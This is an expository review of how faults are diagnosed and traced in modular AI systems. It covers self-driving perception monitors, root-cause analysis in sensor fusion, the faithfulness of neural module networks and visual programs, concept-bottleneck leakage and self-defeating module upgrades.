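Each single fault produces a different pattern of test results, so the program can identify it. But when the camera and lidar both miss the pedestrian, the pattern is the same as for a radar fault. The program chooses the explanation with the fewest faults, so it reports the radar as faulty, even though the radar was the only detector that was right. A car that then ignored the radar would be in more danger than one with no diagnosis. If all three detectors miss the pedestrian, every test passes and the program finds no fault.

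### How many faults a set of checks can identify

A diagnostic graph is $\kappa$-diagnosable if any possible set of test results correctly identifies all the faults, provided there are at most $\kappa$. The system in the table can identify one fault but not two, so its diagnosability is 1.

The idea comes from research on computers that test one another, which goes back to the 1960s. Antonante and colleagues adapt a theorem from that research for graphs in which every test covers exactly two failure modes. It assumes that a test passes if neither fault is present and fails if exactly one is, but may do either if both are. A graph with $N$ failure modes is then $\kappa$-diagnosable if it meets three conditions:

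- $\kappa \le (N-1)/2$, so the faults are always in the minority.
- Each failure mode appears in at least $\kappa$ tests.
- For every whole number $q$ from 0 to $\kappa - 1$, and every group of $N - 2\kappa + q$ failure modes, more than $q$ failure modes outside the group share a test with a member of it. This prevents parts of the system from being too isolated for the rest to check.

If we treat each detector as having one failure mode, the first condition gives $\kappa \le 0.5$ for two detectors, so the tests aren't guaranteed to identify even one fault. With three detectors, $\kappa$ can be 1. Each detector appears in two tests and shares a test with each of the others, so the remaining conditions also hold. Under this theorem, identifying two simultaneous faults would take at least five detectors, which is a lot for one car.

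Having enough modules doesn't help if there are too few tests. The earlier paper *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) gives an example with five processors in a ring, each of which tests only the next one. With more tests, five processors would be enough to identify two faults, but here the limit is one. Suppose processor 5 reports that processor 1 is faulty and every other test passes. Processor 1 may be the only faulty one, or processor 2 may also be faulty and processor 1 may have wrongly passed it, since a faulty processor's test results can't be trusted.

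A further problem with cross-checking modules in a pipeline is that their outputs aren't independent. Suppose a system has a camera detector, a lidar detector and a fusion module that usually follows the lidar. If the camera detects a pedestrian but the lidar misses her, the fusion module will probably miss her too. An engineer who compares the three outputs and sides with the majority will then wrongly blame the camera.

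### When two detectors fail for the same reason

Looking for the smallest set of faults makes sense only if single faults are more likely than combinations. Suppose the radar reports a pedestrian and the camera and lidar don't. Either the radar report is false, or the camera and lidar have both missed a real pedestrian. Say the radar reports a nonexistent pedestrian once in 1,000 observations, and the camera misses a real one once in 100. If the lidar also misses 1% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 observations, and a radar fault is ten times as likely. But if the lidar misses 30% of them, the double miss happens three times in 1,000 observations and is three times as likely as the radar fault. The test results are the same in both cases, so judging which explanation is more likely requires knowing how often the camera and lidar miss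 the same pedestrians.

Detectors can easily fail together for reasons other than fog. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers that produce the same wrong label because they were trained on similar data, an error that comparing the two cannot reveal.

They also developed a probabilistic method that weighs how likely different faults are. It uses a factor graph, which combines each module's usual rate of failure with each test's rates of missed faults and false alarms, and then looks for the most probable set of faults. For a test that covers several failure modes, they recommend the formula

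$$P(\text{pass} \mid f) = \prod_{i} (1-d_i)^{f_i}(1-a_i)^{1-f_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the probability that the test detects fault $i$ and $a_i$ is the probability that it raises a false alarm about it. Suppose $d_i = 0.9$ and $a_i = 0.02$ for both detectors. If only the camera fails, the test passes with probability $0.1 \times 0.98 \approx 0.1$. If both fail, it passes with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$.

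So under the formula, a double fault is easier to detect than a single one. That is reasonable if the detectors make different mistakes, because each mistake is another chance for the test to fail. But if both miss the same pedestrian, the double fault is harder to detect, because the two lists agree and the test will almost certainly pass. The framework allows engineers to add a term to the graph for faults that tend to occur together, but they would need data on how often that happens.

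In a demonstration by Antonante and colleagues, the monitor misses a fault when two detectors make the same error. A simulated car drives towards a deer that is crossing the road. The radar detects the deer and the camera doesn't, so the test between them fails, and the factor graph correctly identifies the camera as faulty 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car would need only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car gets closer, the deer moves out of the radar's field of view and into the lidar's, but the lidar detector misses it too. For a few metres the camera and lidar outputs both indicate a clear road, and the monitor reports no fault until the deer comes back into the radar's view.

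The early alarm would still have been enough to prevent the crash. In ten more runs, at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came 7.54 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms. Antonante and colleagues suggest fixing the gap by keeping the deer in the monitor's memory, since an animal that leaves the radar's view has probably not disappeared.

### The experiment with Apollo

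The main experiment used Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the same simulator. Antonante and colleagues monitored four modules: the camera, lidar and radar detectors, and the fusion module. They applied three tests to each of the six pairs of output lists, one for each type of failure, for a total of 18 tests. They ran the tests every 0.3 seconds in scenes such as an overturned lorry, a cyclist at a junction and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle.

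The test for missed objects compares only the number of objects each list contains in the area that both sensors can see. If the camera misses a pedestrian but also lists one who isn't there, the counts match. The position test pairs up the objects in the two lists and fails if any pair is at least 2.5 metres apart, so it may still detect the problem, but it would report the wrong type of fault.

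Antonante and colleagues compared their methods with two simple rules. One marks everything that a failed test covers as faulty. The other uses a fixed reliability ranking, from radar at the top through fusion and lidar to camera, and when a test comparing two of these fails, it marks the lower-ranked one as faulty.

| Method | Correct verdicts on outputs | Correct verdicts on modules |
|---|---|---|
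| factor graph | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| smallest set of faults | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| reliability ranking | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| blame everything the test covers | 89.1% | 72.1% |

The factor graph's 96.7% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because most failure modes are absent most of the time. There were 165 test samples with 12 output failure modes each, which makes 1,980 verdicts on outputs. Antonante and colleagues also report that 85.22% of the faults it flagged were real, and that it detected 67.12% of the real faults. Together, these figures imply 146 real faults, of which it detected 98 and missed 48, with 17 false alarms. A monitor that never reported a fault would have been right 92.6% of the time. The factor graph makes less than half as many errors as that monitor, so it is clearly useful, but the search for the smallest set of faults is only slightly better than never reporting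 a fault.

The reliability ranking did best on modules, although it uses only an opinion about which sensors to trust, not the overall pattern of results. The difference is small, at 17 verdicts out of 660. When Antonante and colleagues combined the results from two consecutive moments, the factor graph was slightly ahead, with 83.7% against 82.7%. Analysing the pattern of results did not make the faulty module much easier to find in either version.

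Modules are harder to judge than outputs partly because the tests in this experiment only compare lists of objects, so the monitor has to infer from those lists whether a module is at fault. The scoring adds to the difficulty. Antonante and colleagues counted a module as faulty if its output had any of the three types of failure, so one wrong verdict on an output can make the verdict on its module wrong too. If three output verdicts were independent and each right 96.7% of the time, all three would be right only about 90% of the time.

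More importantly for tracing errors, this way of counting faults also marks a module as faulty when it only passes on an earlier module's error. If all three detectors miss a pedestrian, she will be absent from the fused list too, and the experiment's ground truth will mark the fusion module as faulty even if it merged the lists perfectly. So the 83.0% measures how well the method finds modules with wrong outputs, not how well it finds the module where an error began.

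The guarantees for Apollo depend on how reliable the tests are:

| Assumption about the tests | Diagnosability |
|---|---|
| a test fails whenever any fault it covers is present | 5 |
| the same, except that it may pass if every fault it covers is present | 3 |
| a test passes if there is no fault, and may do either if there is one | 0 |

These numbers count failure modes, not modules. A pedestrian missing from the camera list counts as two failure modes, one for the list and one for the camera detector. Two faulty modules therefore involve at least four failure modes, so a diagnosability of 3 guarantees a correct answer only when a single module is faulty. Antonante and colleagues describe the last kind of test as the easiest to build, and they assumed it in their own search for the smallest set of faults. With this kind of test, the search may still find the right faults, but this isn't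 guaranteed.

Engineers who only want to know that something is wrong don't need the more complicated methods. Raising an alarm whenever any test failed was right in 89.1% of samples, compared with 76.7% for the factor graph, which sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. The factor graph needs no ground truth while the car is driving, but it first had to learn its probabilities from 1,320 simulated samples with known faults, and those probabilities may not hold on real roads.

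### Tracing failures in sensor fusion

Cross-checks can show that several lists are wrong without showing which of those errors changed the final output. To find out which did, Wang, Zhou and colleagues return to substitution tests, which require the correct answers, in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They add a way to reduce the number of reruns.

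IRCA starts from a map of which modules feed which. Where two branches meet at a fusion module, it corrects the output of the branch with fewer modules behind it and reruns the system. If the fusion module's output is then right, IRCA keeps that branch and drops the other. If the output is still wrong, IRCA drops the corrected branch and marks the fusion module itself as a cause, because its output was wrong despite a correct input. Within the remaining chain, IRCA corrects half the modules at a time to narrow the search.

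Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested IRCA on Autoware in a simulator, using seven groups of real faults that developers had reported on GitHub, such as failures to recognise buses, traffic cones or cyclists next to cars. IRCA needed about three reruns and under five minutes per failure. It averaged 95.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both naming modules that work correctly and missing faulty ones.

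The 95.4 is generous because it compares IRCA's answer only with the branch it matched best. A missed traffic cone, for example, had separate causes on three branches, and correcting the modules on any one branch was enough to make the cone appear. For the system that combines camera and lidar, IRCA scored 97.5 under this rule, 78.3 when the correct answer included the faulty modules on all branches, and 65.4 when its scores against each branch were averaged. The higher score is fair for an engineer who wants a quick repair and needs only one branch, but the lower scores are more useful to an investigator who wants to know everything that went wrong.

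IRCA did find faults that the developers could act on. In the traffic cone case, it identified a validation module that was discarding cones the lidar detector had found, and a fix went to GitHub. In another case, a car stopped in front of an uphill ramp. IRCA ruled out the object recognition modules, and further analysis showed that the planner was reading unfiltered lidar points as well as the finished object list, and had mistaken the ramp for an obstacle. As with UniAD, the object list did not record everything the planner used.

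### Tests on real vehicles

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also put Autoware on a real car with one lidar and one camera, and let it drive around a small community. People on site compared the car's list of objects with what they could see, and recorded two failures. In the first, the car missed a pedestrian standing close to a parked car, about 13 metres ahead. IRCA attributed the miss to the module that groups nearby lidar points into objects, and the car detected the pedestrian when that module's output was replaced with a correct one. In the second, the car missed a traffic cone 10 metres ahead, and detected it when the lidar detector and the validation module were corrected together.

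These results show that substitution can work on data from a real car. They don't give a success rate, because there were only two failures, both similar to ones the team had already studied in the simulator. The method also depended on people noticing the pedestrian and the cone, so it could not have started from a failure that nobody saw.

*Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (Orf, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) describes a different approach, used on self-driving shuttle buses in Germany that carry passengers in ordinary traffic with a safety driver on board. Many of the checks cover whether messages arrive, how often and how late, but not what they contain. The system also has a map of which parts depend on which others. If a part fails, the display marks everything that depends on it as "ignored", so that the driver sees only the source of the fault.

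Orf and colleagues tested this by deliberately causing faults. When they cut off a sensor without using the map, errors appeared in the sensor, localisation and perception groups, and the driver couldn't tell which came first. With the map, only the sensor group kept showing an error, though localisation showed one briefly at the start because its check responded faster than the sensor's. When they made localisation fail instead, perception switched to "ignored" and the sensors stayed at "OK". The system also ignored missing messages from the planner while the shuttle was waiting at a stop, since they didn't matter then.

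This is good evidence that modules help people trace a dead sensor or a crashed program. Orf and colleagues demonstrated six scenarios but don't report how often the system names the right part in everyday service. The map can also hide faults. If a sensor fails and the perception software develops an unrelated fault at the same moment, the driver sees only the sensor fault until someone fixes it. A pedestrian detector that sends an empty list on time, 30 times a second, would also pass every check on message frequency and delay.

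## Do modules do what their names say?

The methods for finding a faulty module depend on the modules' names being accurate. Someone who reads an empty list from a "pedestrian detector" assumes that the module looks for pedestrians and that later modules use its list. Faithfulness is the degree to which a module's output reflects the task its name describes and the system uses that output to reach its answer.

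If either assumption is false, blaming a module for an error or ruling it out is not very informative. Suppose a system decides whether all the dogs in a photograph are black. One module finds the dogs, a second keeps only the black ones, and a third compares the two counts. If "find dogs" has learned to find only black dogs, the counts always match and the system always answers yes. An engineer who looks into a wrong answer will see that "find dogs" missed a brown dog, and may conclude that the module has trouble recognising brown dogs, when in fact it learned to leave them out. Now suppose instead that the third module computes its answer directly from the photograph and not from the boxes it receives. Correcting the output of "find dogs" then changes nothing, so a substitution test will clear "find dogs" even if it finds no dogs at all.

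### Scoring each step of a neural module network

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens in neural module networks, the design with the "red" module that nobody taught about red. Their image task, NLVR2, gives the network two photographs and a sentence, and asks whether the sentence is true. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

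`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

A detector proposes 36 boxes in each photograph. The "find" and "filter" modules then give each box a probability of belonging in their output. Normally another network writes the program, but Subramanian and colleagues supplied programs based on people's breakdowns of the sentences, so that mistakes in the program wouldn't be blamed on the modules. In the basic version, the modules learned only from whether the final answer was right.

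For 536 examples, people drew the boxes that each module should have selected. A module selects a box if it gives it a probability above 0.5, and the selection is correct if the box overlaps a drawn one well enough. Precision $P$ is the share of selected boxes that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of drawn boxes that the module found. The faithfulness score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

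A perfect score is 1, but the proposed boxes don't always fit the objects, so the best possible average was 0.89.

| Version | Correct answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| single network, no modules | 71.7% | not applicable |
| modules with a flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| modules with a counter that only adds | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| modules with a graph counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| graph counter, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
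| graph counter, modules pre-trained on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| graph counter, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The network with the flexible counter answers almost as well as the single network, but only 7% of the boxes its modules selected were correct when Subramanian and colleagues pooled all the examples. Its program looks like an explanation of how it reaches its answers, even when the modules don't do what their names say. In one case, "find" gave most boxes meaningless probabilities, and the counter still produced the right number, three.

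The flexible counter receives the boxes' visual features as well as their probabilities, so it can learn to find and filter objects by itself. When it does, training provides no signal to correct the modules before it.

### What made the modules more faithful

One remedy is to make the counter less capable. The simplest version adds up the probabilities. It has no settings of its own to adjust, so if a photograph shows three llamas and the probabilities add up to 1.2, training can reduce the error only by changing the output of "find". But this counter counts an object twice if two boxes cover it, and it counts 20 empty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. The graph counter avoids most of these errors. It has fewer than 300 adjustable numbers, which it uses to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes, and it doesn't receive the visual features.

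Another remedy is to hide the rest of the sentence from a module. Language networks usually represent each word together with its context, so in "red car" the numbers for "car" already contain some information about "red". "Find car" can then learn to find only red cars, which makes "filter red" redundant. In one example, "find llamas" selected no llamas, presumably because the sentence also contained the word "eating" and the llamas in the picture weren't eating. When Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the other words, the module found the llamas.

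The third remedy is to train modules on their own tasks. Subramanian and colleagues pre-trained "find" and "filter" on a different set of questions that had labelled boxes, such as "Are there any red cars?" With all three remedies, faithfulness rose from 0.11 to 0.47 and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. "Find" improved most, from 0.12 to 0.52. "Relocate", which moves from an object to something near it or part of it, such as from a dog to its tongue, was not pre-trained this way and fell from 0.27 to 0.21.

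Even 0.47 is only about half of what was possible. The scores also depend a lot on the scoring method. Under three other ways of averaging or matching boxes, the most faithful version scored between 0.38 and 0.62 and the least faithful between 0.11 and 0.39, but the most faithful version scored higher under each method. Faithfulness also varied with the object. "Find" scored 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins, so whether a module can be trusted may change from one trace to the next.

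### The same test on text

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment on DROP, a set of questions about passages of text, many of which require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The modules here spread a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. For 215 questions, people marked the stretches of text $s_1, \dots, s_N$ that each module should have picked out, and the score was

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j \in s_i} p_j$$

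where $p_j$ is the probability on word $j$. Lower is better, because the score grows when a module puts little probability on a marked stretch. (With several stretches, even a perfect module can't reach zero, since it has to divide its probability between them.)

| Version | Answer score (higher is better) | Faithfulness error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| no example programs, with a shortcut module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
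| no example programs, without the shortcut | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| example programs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| example programs, some modules supervised | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| example programs, no sorting or comparing modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |

The shortcut module takes an answer directly from the passage, skipping the named steps. Removing it made the other modules more faithful but lowered the answer score by 2.7 points. Supervising the modules that find numbers and dates worked better, because it nearly halved the faithfulness error and slightly improved the answers.

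Leaving modules out can also do harm. To find the longest touchdown, a program should find all the touchdowns and then pick the largest number. Without a module for picking the largest, the "find touchdown" module has to find the longest one, so its name no longer describes what it does. Subramanian and colleagues report an error of 8.4 for this design, compared with 6.5 for the supervised version. A faithful design therefore needs a module for every step, and no module should be powerful enough to perform another's step.

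Faithful modules coped better with new kinds of question on DROP, but not on NLVR2. For DROP, Subramanian and colleagues trained the network on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than". The answer score was 78.3 with supervised modules and 32.3 without supervision. In three similar tests on NLVR2, the least faithful network tended to do best. Good results on new data are therefore not evidence that the modules do what their names say.

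### Visual programs

Visual programs such as those generated by VisProg and ViperGPT call pretrained vision modules, which removes the cause of most of the problems above. An off-the-shelf detector isn't rewarded during training for also doing the counting, and the counter is a line of ordinary code that has no access to the image.

*pySpatial* (2026) describes a system that writes programs to reconstruct a scene in 3D and view it from new positions. The paper calls these programs "inherently interpretable" because researchers can inspect, debug and change them. The code does record exactly which modules ran, but the program may not match the user's question, and a module may return a wrong result when the program calls it.

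VisProg's main source of error has shifted from its programs to its vision modules. In 2022, Gupta and Kembhavi found that badly written programs caused the most errors on GQA, a set of compositional questions about photographs. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, ran VisProg with a newer language model and inspected 100 examples from each of three sets of questions, including GQA. They found very few bad programs, and most of the errors came from the vision modules. Such errors can usually be traced to one call to one module, but the code doesn't show why the neural network inside that module made the mistake.

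The balance also depends on the task. In *No Labels, No Problem*, Marsili and Gkioxari (2025) first trained the language model to write better programs while keeping the vision modules fixed. They then improved the object detector and reran the same programs.

| Test | Original system | Better programs | Better programs and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni3D-Bench (3D sizes and distances) | 37.5 | 43.9 | 44.0 |
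| BLINK (counting and spatial relations) | 63.9 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| VSR (spatial relations) | 68.2 | 70.3 | 75.6 |
| RoboSpatial (whether objects fit, and where) | 60.5 | 61.8 | 69.5 |
| CountBenchQA (counting) | 68.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |

Nearly all the gain on 3D questions came from the programs, while all the gain on counting came from the detector. The 3D test has only 100 questions, so a difference of a point or two means little. An engineer who used one of these tests to decide which part to blame could easily blame the wrong part on another test.

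### Right answers from wrong programs

A wrong program can still produce a right answer, especially when there are few possible answers. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions, and 80% of its programs are sound and answer correctly 90% of the time, while the other 20% are nonsense but answer correctly 50% of the time. The system is right 82% of the time, and about one in eight of its right answers comes from a nonsense program.

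In *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had people check 100 programs that had answered GQA questions correctly, and report that 33% of the programs were wrong. (Their introduction says only 33% were correct, but this seems to be a slip, because its other figures fit 33% being wrong.) In a more detailed evaluation, two experienced programmers graded 77 of 100 such programs as fully correct and 14 as incorrect. They often disagreed about the exact grade, so the true share of wrong programs could be anywhere from about one in seven to one in three. The 33% is for programs written by CodeLlama-7B, a small and now old model. Given what Wan and colleagues found, the share is probably lower today.

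Panagopoulou and colleagues use visual unit tests to find programs that give the right answer for the wrong reason. A language model writes descriptions of several images, each with the expected answer to the user's question. For "Is there a dog on the bed?", the images might show a dog on a bed, a dog beside a bed and an empty bed. An image model generates the images, and the program has to answer correctly for each. A program that only checks whether the picture contains a dog will fail on the second image, even if it happened to be right about the user's photograph.

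With five candidate programs and five tests per question, choosing the program that passed the most tests raised CodeLlama-7B's accuracy on GQA from 36% to 49%. Taking the most common answer of the five programs gave 42.5%. The programmers also graded more of the chosen programs as fully correct (86 of 100) and fewer as incorrect (5 of 100). The tests are not very reliable. Human judges found that only 75% of the images matched the expected answer, and most mismatches were due to a missing object. Still, when Panagopoulou and colleagues inspected 40 programs that had failed the tests but answered correctly, they found 65% of them unreliable.

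Faulty programs that reach the right answer through a shortcut make errors harder to trace, because nobody investigates a right answer. Such a program stays in use until its shortcut fails on some picture.

### Training modules from final answers again

Off-the-shelf modules are often not good enough, so researchers have started to train them further. Some of these training methods bring back the original problem. Wan and colleagues train VisProg's modules using only the answers to complete questions. VisProg normally keeps only the best box from its detector and the best answer from its question-answering module, but Wan and colleagues keep all the probabilities so they can calculate how changing a module would change the final answer.

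One of their examples asks whether a photograph shows either a laptop or a chair made of plastic. If the module gives a probability $p_1$ that the laptop is plastic and $p_2$ that the chair is, the program's answer is

$$P(\text{yes}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

In the example, the laptop is plastic, and training raised $p_1$ from 0.30 to 0.99. If only the chair were plastic, the correct final answer would still be yes. Raising either probability would bring the program closer to that answer, so training would also push the module towards calling a metal laptop plastic. Other questions in the training data may correct this. Wan and colleagues also begin with programs that call only one vision module, where such confusion is less likely.

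Wan and colleagues report evidence on both sides. Training raised accuracy on GQA by 3.7 points, and by 2.6 points when they deliberately spoiled half of the training programs by swapping modules or giving them the wrong inputs. This shows robustness, as they say, but it also shows that accuracy can improve even when modules are often trained on the wrong task or input. But modules trained on GQA also improved VisProg by 4.1 points on a different set of questions, compared with 1.7 points for a single network trained on GQA in the usual way. That would be surprising if the modules had learned only tricks specific to GQA. Their breakdown of errors can't show whether the modules do what their names say, because it covers only wrong final answers and so leaves out cases where an intermediate answer was wrong but the final answer was right.

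Marsili and Gkioxari avoid the problem by training the detector on detection. They set it to propose too many boxes, had a vision-language model reject the bad ones, and trained the detector on the rest. In a sample they checked by hand, the remaining boxes scored 75% on a measure that penalizes both wrong boxes and missed objects, so the training data contained a fair number of mistakes. But the detector's score on the COCO detection benchmark rose slightly, from 48.4 to 48.7, which is direct evidence that it still detects objects.

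### Whether the rest of the system uses the output

A module can do its job perfectly and still have no influence on the system's output, as with the object list that UniAD's planner can bypass. A good way to check for this is to replace the module's output with the correct one. In *DeSpatial*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about a video of a room, such as how far apart two objects are. The agent, a small vision-language model, calls a perception tool that returns objects as 3D boxes, then chooses other tools to measure and compare them.

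The agent scored 98.2% on 4,030 questions of five types when the perception tool returned the true boxes. On questions about object size, it scored 99.4% with true boxes but 49.7% with boxes from an ordinary combination of segmentation and depth models. The agent still had to choose which objects to ask for and which calculations to do, so its high scores with true boxes show that it can use them as intended. Most of the error therefore comes from perception. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the 98.2% is somewhat inflated, because the true boxes match the benchmark's official answers, including any mistakes in them, and because other kinds of question may depend less on boxes.

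They also describe errors that don't clearly belong to one module, because each module may be nearly right about its own task while their combined output is wrong. The segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to a chair, and the depth model estimates how far away each pixel is. Where the two disagree about the chair's edges or the gaps in its back, the system counts some points on the floor as part of the chair and makes the box labelled "chair" too large.

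Agents don't always use correct information, however. *Pursuing Minimal Sufficiency in Spatial Reasoning* (2025) describes a system in which one agent handles perception and another does the reasoning. In one failure, the perception agent correctly reported that an object was to the south, but the reasoning agent redid the calculation by hand, invented a false rule of geometry and overruled the report. The error would not have appeared in a log of the perception output alone. A fixed program can't overrule a detector this way. Replacing it with agents that can reconsider each result makes the system more flexible but weakens the link between a module's output and the answer.

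### Hidden information in a concept bottleneck

Concept bottleneck models predict readable attributes and then base their answer on those predictions alone, but this does not guarantee that they use the attributes themselves. A predicted attribute can also carry information about the answer that has nothing to do with the attribute, a problem called leakage.

Suppose a model distinguishes two equally common species of bird using one attribute, a black crown. Of species A, 60% have a black crown, and of species B, 40% do. Someone who knows only whether the crown is black can guess the species correctly 60% of the time at best. But the model passes on a number between 0 and 1, and joint training can turn its decimals into a code:

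| Bird | Black crown | Value the model passes on | Species the model names | Species it names if a person enters 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 60% of the species | yes | 0.9 | A | A |
| A, 40% of the species | no | 0.2 | A | B |
| B, 40% of the species | yes | 0.8 | B | A |
| B, 60% of the species | no | 0.1 | B | B |

An auditor who rounds the values to yes or no will find every attribute and every species correct. But the crown can't explain most of this success, because the true crown attribute has about 0.03 bits of mutual information with the species. The value the model passes on has a full bit, so the other 0.97 bits are leakage.

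Leakage also spoils human corrections. If a person looks at each bird and enters the true value as 1 or 0, this erases the code, and the model gets only 60% of species right, down from 100%. The corrections are accurate, but the rest of the model was relying on other information in the "black crown" slot. A user who doesn't know this might wrongly conclude that people should not interfere with the model.

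Leakage doesn't require joint training. Suppose engineers first train the attribute predictor only on attributes, and species B lives in shady woods. The predictor will be less certain about crowns in dark photographs, so its values for B will tend to be closer to 0.5. If the engineers then train the second stage on those values, it can learn that uncertainty suggests species B. Training the second stage on the true attributes, as Koh and colleagues also tried, prevents it from learning this. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 before passing it on removes the decimals, but in a model with a hundred attributes, errors in some of the unimportant ones could still carry information.

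These measures usually reduce accuracy when the list of attributes is incomplete, as the simpler counters did in neural module networks. A simple way to look for leakage is to train a fresh classifier on the true attributes and compare it with the model. If the model's second stage is clearly more accurate with predicted attributes than any classifier can be with true ones, the extra accuracy must come from information other than the attributes. A model that does worse can still leak a lot, because poor attribute predictions may lower its accuracy.

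### Checking where the evidence lies

Another check is to find which part of the image a module's answer came from. If the value for "black crown" depends mainly on the trees in the background, the module isn't measuring the crown, even if its answer is right.

*NeSySpec* (Basciano, Antenori and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system that checks the declared specifications of aircraft, such as dimensions and masses, against physical rules and photographs. Its vision part has several outputs, each for one visible property of the aircraft. For each output, the system can compute a class activation map, which shows how much each region of the image contributed to the result.

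Basciano and colleagues add a rule to the training: if an output asserts its property, its evidence should lie on the part of the aircraft that the property describes. Let $a$ be how strongly the output asserts the property, and $b$ how well the evidence falls on the right part, both between 0 and 1. The degree to which the rule holds is

$$1 - a + ab$$

If the system predicts a property with $a = 0.9$ but its evidence lies mostly outside the part, with $b = 0.2$, the rule holds only to degree 0.28. Moving the evidence onto the part, so that $b = 0.9$, raises this to 0.91. If the system barely predicts the property, with $a = 0.1$, the rule holds to at least 0.9 wherever the evidence lies. The training signal to move the evidence is proportional to $a$, so training mainly affects the evidence for properties that the system predicts strongly.

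This makes a wrong answer easier to examine, because the final report links each visual claim to a part of the aircraft. But a map in the right place doesn't prove that the module judged the right property. A map centred on the engines could come from a module that counts engines or from one that recognises their colour. Training also rewards well-placed maps, so they are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they would be in a network that wasn't trained to produce them. Basciano and colleagues therefore also compare the system with parts that people marked by hand.

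Given one matching and one mismatched pair of satellite image and specification, the system ranked the mismatched pair as more suspicious 99.4% of the time, compared with 74.8% for a vision-language model asked directly. This shows the complete check works well on the 16 test aircraft, but a system could do well on it even with its maps in the wrong places.

### Experts that get their names afterwards

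The experts in a mixture-of-experts model have no assigned tasks, so there is no official description for their behavior to depart from. But a researcher who sees that the router sends many pictures of birds to expert 17 may start to call it the bird expert, and that name may be wrong. The results of Lasy and colleagues, and of Luthra, on language models give little reason to expect such names to be accurate.

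Routers in vision models often work on small patches of an image, and most patches in a photograph of a bird may show sky or leaves. An expert that receives many patches from bird photographs could therefore specialize in leaves. To find out, a researcher would have to look at the patches the router sends to it, not just the labels of the photographs.

A stronger test is to remove the expert and see what gets worse. If accuracy falls by 10 points on birds and 1 point on everything else, "bird expert" is a fair summary of what the model uses it for. If accuracy falls by 10 points on birds and 8 on vehicles, the name is misleading, however many birds the router sends to that expert. If accuracy doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the router will send the patches to other experts, which may have learned much the same thing. The removed expert may have been doing exactly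 what its name suggests, but an investigator couldn't use the name to locate an error if several other experts could do the same job.

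## Does repairing one module repair the system?

A programmer can replace a sorting routine with a faster one without checking the rest of the program, because both meet the same specification, which is to take a list and return the same items in order. A pedestrian detector has a specification for its output format, but nobody can write down which boxes it should produce for every possible image. Sculley, Holt and colleagues point out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that engineers use machine learning for exactly the tasks whose rules they can't write. A later module therefore learns from whatever the detector produces, including its systematic errors.

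Suppose a detector always places pedestrians half a metre too close, and engineers train a tracker to turn the detector's boxes into true positions. The tracker learns to add half a metre. If someone then corrects the detector, the tracker still adds half a metre and places every pedestrian half a metre too far away.

Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Google, call this kind of dependence entanglement and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In the worst case, which they call an improvement deadlock, each model in a chain corrects the errors of the one before, and improving any of them makes the whole system worse. Other teams may also use a model's output without its owners knowing, so the owners can't warn them about changes. The paper draws on experience and contains no experiments, but Nushi and colleagues measured a similar effect in a captioning system, where correcting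 the verbs made the captions slightly worse.

Some repairs to a module don't disrupt the modules that depend on it. When De Fauw and colleagues retrained their segmentation network for a new scanner, it again produced the kind of tissue map that the classifier had learned from. An upgrade that changes the kind of output a module produces is riskier.

Retraining the tracker would fix the half-metre error. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) asked in *Fixes That Fail* whether a better module can make the system worse even after engineers retrain everything that depends on it.

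### Self-defeating improvements

Let $v$ be a module and $w$ a later module that uses its output. Engineers replace $v$ with $v'$ and retrain $w$ by the same method, which gives $w'$. If $\ell$ is a module's error on a fixed test set, the change is a self-defeating improvement when

$$\ell_v(v') \le \ell_v(v) \quad \text{but} \quad \ell_w(w') > \ell_w(w)$$

for at least one later module. Some researchers assume that this doesn't happen. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025), for example, bases its analysis on the assumption that a better model in one module can only help the others.

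Wu and colleagues split the later module's error into three parts. Let $R_0$ be the lowest expected error that any predictor could reach on the later task. The lowest error rises to $R_1$ if the predictor has to work from $v$'s output, and to $R_2$ if it must also be one that the later module's design can represent. If $R_3$ is the error of the module $w$ that engineers actually get from training, then

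$$R_3 - R_0 = \underbrace{(R_1 - R_0)}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{(R_2 - R_1)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{(R_3 - R_2)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

An upgrade to $v$ can increase any of them:

- Upstream error rises if the new output lacks something the later module needs. For example, a network may get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which ruins a later module that identifies breeds.
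- Approximation error rises if the later module is too simple to use the new output, as when it can only separate two classes with a straight line and the more accurate output needs a curve.
- Estimation error rises if the later module could use the new output but has too few training examples to learn how.

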